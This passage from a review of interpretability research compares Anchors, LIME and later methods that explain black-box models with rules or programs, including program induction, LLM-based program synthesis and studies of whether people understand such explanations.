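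Lopardo and colleagues proved that anchors can omit a word that the classifier relies on if the word occurs often enough in the text. The software replaces each occurrence independently with a probability of one half. Suppose a classifier gives a positive rating only to reviews that contain both "great" and "food", and a review has "great" once and "food" five times. At least one "food" remains in 31 of 32 perturbations on average, so the rule "great" alone has a precision of 0.97 and qualifies as an anchor, even though it doesn't show the user that "food" matters. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, and *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) found that LIME identified the right words in classifiers of this kind.

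### Better and faster rules

The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats LIME and Anchors as the two basic designs for explaining single predictions with a simpler model, and notes that researchers widely use Anchors as a baseline.

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sampling search with a constraint solver, a general program for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of conditions. The method fixes the maximum length of a rule and looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample. It scores a rule as if it predicted the opposite label wherever its condition fails, so during the search the rule behaves like a small program. In the example with 100 perturbations, this score would choose A over the empty rule, because A makes 32 mistakes and the empty rule makes 40.

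Their main version had a lower error than Anchors on all 25 datasets. On a credit approval dataset, its error was 12%, compared with 97% for Anchors. A gap that large is a reason for caution. Koriche and colleagues explain that the rules from Anchors sometimes predicted a different label from the model's, which the definition of an anchor rules out, so the software or its settings may partly explain the gap. They also measured errors on random combinations of yes/no features, many of which could not describe a real record. Their solver often ran until its 60-second limit, while Anchors took less than a second.

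*ReasonX* (2026) fits a decision tree to the model and takes its rules from the tree. In tests on 100 cases, these rules were longer than those from Anchors but had higher precision and coverage. The method was also roughly ten to a hundred times faster because it doesn't query the model again for each explanation.

Speed matters most when each query takes a lot of computation, as with language models. In tests by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), the original algorithm took an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by Llama 3 8B. Their version, *MAnchors*, stores broad, incomplete rules from earlier explanations. For a new input, it retrieves the rule from the most similar earlier input, swaps in the closest matching words, and adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. This cut the average to 59 seconds. The rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, and their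 coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, because a reused rule may contain words that matter little for the new input.

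## Later work on programs as explanations

Singh and colleagues ended their paper with plans to add loops and variables to the language, to replace simulated annealing with a search that could handle larger problems, and to test programs on real applications with users.

Their best-known later work on explanations took other directions. The 2018 Anchors paper does not cite the programs paper. Neither does Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Guestrin and Singh supervised. The thesis has chapters on LIME, Anchors, contradictions between a model's answers, and rules that find bugs in text models by rewording a question without changing its meaning and checking whether the answer changes. Its closing chapter on open problems does not mention programs as explanations. Guestrin (2022) taught LIME, Anchors and the bug-finding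 rules in *AI Ethics*, a Stanford lecture.

The thesis also returns to a point from the June 2016 position paper, that people with different goals need different explanations. Ribeiro's example is someone who was refused a loan and wants to know what to change. LIME's weights help with that, whereas an anchor only gives conditions that guarantee a refusal. The anchor is more useful to the system's designer, who wants to know where the predictions are stable. Neither explanation would reveal that the model favours applicants who write "Director of Marketing" over those who write "Marketing Director".

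This only partly weakens the case for a single language for all explanations. A language with both sums and rules can give each reader an explanation in a different form, as the 2016 paper proposed. But the applicant and the designer also need different searches, even if both explanations are written in Python, and finding the job-title bug requires different perturbations.

Ribeiro also writes that short, separate rules are easier to interpret than decision lists or trees. This is an argument against nested programs, but not against programs made of separate "if" lines. He expects that explaining whole models may require a different "language" from explaining single predictions.

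The last slide of Guestrin's lecture lists common problems with explanation methods: they are too simplistic, unstable, not causal, and not focused on what the user needs to know. More expressive programs would help mainly with the first.

### Variables, relations and memory

Other researchers built explanations in richer languages. *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017) introduced the π-machine, which observes a system's states and actions and writes a program that would act the same way. The programs resemble LISP, a language built from nested function calls. The paper cites LIME as an inspiration but does not cite *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*.

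The π-machine starts with an empty program and adds one function call at a time. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in each candidate, and the gradients also show which part of the program to extend next. A\* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, always continues from the candidate with the lowest sum of error and complexity. Complexity is a weighted count of the program's depth, adjustable numbers and variables. A shorter program therefore scores better than a longer one with the same error, which was not the case in the 2016 prototype.

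Penkov and Ramamoorthy tested the π-machine on a neural network that plays the video game Pong. The network takes the screen image as input, but the π-machine received the positions of the ball and both paddles from a detector the researchers supplied. After observing one game, the π-machine found its best program in 38 rounds of search, at about three seconds each. The program moves the paddle according to a weighted difference between the ball's position and the paddle's. Over 100 games it scored 11.1 on average, compared with 18.9 for the network and 9.3 for human players.

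These scores measure how well the program plays, not how often it chooses the same move as the network, so its fidelity to the network is unknown. The language had variables, but its only functions were adding, subtracting and scaling vectors, so the programs could not contain an "if". The Pong program is a linear formula, which LIME could have expressed if given the same positions as features.

Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, made better use of variables. Their method, LIME-Aleph, explains one image at a time:

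1. LIME selects the few patches of the image that matter most.
2. The method records each patch's colour and the spatial relations between patches, such as "left of" or "on".
3. For each relation, it swaps the two patches and gives the altered image to the classifier.
4. Aleph, a system that learns logical rules from examples, looks for a rule that fits the images the classifier still accepts and excludes the others.

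The result is a rule in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical statements. A variable in the rule can stand for any patch, so the rule can express that some green square is to the left of some blue square. LIME's weights can only show that both squares matter.

For a network trained on exactly that concept, Aleph found the correct rule from seven versions of one image. It did less well on towers, where the network had learned to accept a blue square with a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. From eleven images, Aleph produced a rule that was correct for nine but only ruled out having the cyan square at the bottom. Rabold and colleagues concede that their tower rules are too general. All the images were artificial, with coloured squares on a regular grid, and the researchers chose in advance which relations a rule could include.

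Programs written by language models are less restricted. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write many Python programs that might explain an agent's observed behaviour. The paper justifies using Python partly because it is readable and Turing-complete, much as Singh and colleagues argued for programs in 2016. However, it prompts the model to assume that the agent switches between a finite number of internal states and acts without randomness.

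In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used programs with memory to imitate rock-paper-scissors players. The data came from 300-round games that 411 people and four language models played against simple bots. In each round, the program receives both players' last moves, the reward and its stored state. It returns a probability for each possible next move and an updated state.

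Wang and colleagues searched for programs using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. They scored each program on how well it predicted moves in held-out games and on its Halstead effort, a software engineering measure that uses a program's operators and operands to estimate how hard its code is to understand. These two scores correspond to the loss and the complexity penalty in the 2016 paper.

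The programs predicted the players' moves better than the baseline models. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of its opponent than the program for humans did, and also took into account what other moves would have earned. Wang and colleagues caution that a program that predicts well may not describe how the player decides. Still, their work accomplishes most of the first task. Python has loops as well as variables, although a program that runs afresh in each round has little need for loops.

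### From exhaustive search to language models

Early methods could often handle only small problems. In *Why did you do that?* (2019), Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues presented RICE, which explains a whole model with a logic program. They trained a small network to decide whether a car should stop or go from a traffic light's colour and distance. For each colour, RICE varied the distance one metre at a time and kept the points where the decision changed, along with the two ends of the range.

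This was a good way to choose examples. The training rule was to stop at amber between 10 and 80 metres, and the probing showed that the network's limits were closer to 9 and 78. But the program synthesiser, which can in principle write recursive programs, could not handle the resulting twelve examples. Paçacı and colleagues removed the amber and green examples and gave it the four for red. It returned a program that only checks whether the distance is less than 60 metres.

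*Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) uses a more specialised search, combining LIME with FOLD, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions. On a credit dataset, the combination took 15 seconds, compared with 1,680 for Aleph. Its average F1 over ten datasets was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Aleph with or without LIME.

Singh and colleagues expected progress to come from differentiable program induction, which searches for programs by gradient descent. The π-machine uses gradients but still has to try program structures one by one. In a later approach, a language model proposes likely programs and a computer runs each one to see whether it works.

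In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and someone's wrong answer, and the model suggested changes to a few lines of the program. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

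On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the method reproduced 52.5% of people's wrong answers. A search that tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, reproduced 25.8%. The language model made only 15 suggestions per answer, yet recovered 89% of the matching programs found by that search. The method also reproduced about half of the wrong answers given by AI models.

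Some of the programs are easy to interpret. In one puzzle, the correct program effectively loops through eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and keeps the one that fits. Two common wrong answers match programs that always apply the same transformation, and so don't need 14 lines of the original.

This is good evidence that language models make program search practical, but LeGris and colleagues had the advantage of starting from a correct program. Singh and colleagues didn't have one, and most black-box models don't come with one. Each program also only had to match one output. The median wrong answer had two different matching programs, and it's impossible to tell from that answer alone which one is closer to the solver's rule.

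A language model can also choose its own test inputs. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) distinguishes this from an easier setting to run, in which the language model gets only randomly chosen inputs and their outputs, as the 2016 search did. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra choose the inputs for 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. It wrote code to query each model, typically in about 12 rounds over 16 minutes, and then wrote a formula that imitates the model.

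The formulas reproduced the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.959 for a formula that an analyst fitted by a standard method. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were least accurate for neural networks, at 0.941. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights hardly helped for the two networks where Liu and Yang tried it, with an R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), found the same for simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights, as long as the language model could run calculations.

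These formulas use sums, products and thresholds, so the 2016 language could express them. But they had a median of 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's. If each term needs a coefficient, a feature, a multiplication and an addition, a formula of that length has over 500 nodes, whereas the prototype allowed seven. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not read such a formula at a glance. The search scales, but in this case the results lack the readability that programs were supposed to provide.

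GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in each model. In 69 of 72 runs, it found the flaw that Liu and Yang had planted, and it almost always listed that flaw first. However, 60% of its checkable reports failed an automatic test. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. An explanation that a computer can run is easier to check than a list of claims in English, a practical advantage of programs that the 2016 paper hardly mentions.

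### Do people understand the programs?

No published study seems to have taken up the third task yet, which is to measure whether people predict a black-box model's behavior better after reading a program that imitates it. Penkov and Ramamoorthy did not test any readers, and Rabold and colleagues left this for future work.

Such a study could follow an experiment in Ribeiro's thesis, which used a classifier deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same test with programs would require features that a program can refer to, such as "snow", but a table of patient records with a planted flaw would work equally well.

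The closest existing study is in *Summarization Programs* (2022), which describes a system that summarises documents through a tree of text operations. Participants saw ten examples of these trees, then tried to predict the trees for new documents. The results suggested that people could learn the system's patterns, but there were only three participants, all authors of the paper. The trees are also part of how the system works rather than an imitation of it.

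In RICE's example, the program has the car stop if a red light is less than 60 metres away and go otherwise. The paper's English translation reverses this, so a car that followed it would drive through a nearby red light and brake for a distant one. The mistake is weak evidence that even simple programs can be hard to read, since this one has a single condition and the people who mistranslated it had designed the method.

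Most researchers instead estimate readability with a formula. Wang and colleagues, for example, used Halstead effort. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) trains simpler models to imitate neural networks that control agents, translates these models into one programming language, and compares them on two measures that need no human readers. This resembles the 2016 idea of using program length to compare different forms of explanation. But such measures can only rank programs by how hard they are expected to be to read.

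Asking people what they think of an explanation isn't enough to evaluate it either. Hase and Bansal found that users gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, yet these did not clearly help them predict the model. Programs that mix several forms could have the same problem. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch the predictions and explanations change. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help, even when the model was linear. Programs might do better, but their familiar syntax doesn't guarantee it.

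A proper test could follow Hase and Bansal's design. Participants would first predict a model's outputs without help, then see either a program or a LIME chart for one prediction, and then predict what the model does when the input changes. Researchers would also have to record participants' programming experience, because the 2016 argument relies on readers who can already read code.

Using language models instead of people as the participants would be cheaper. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both to evaluate explanations in words. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can bypass the explanation. A language model that can already guess how a classifier will rate a film review may score well without using the program.
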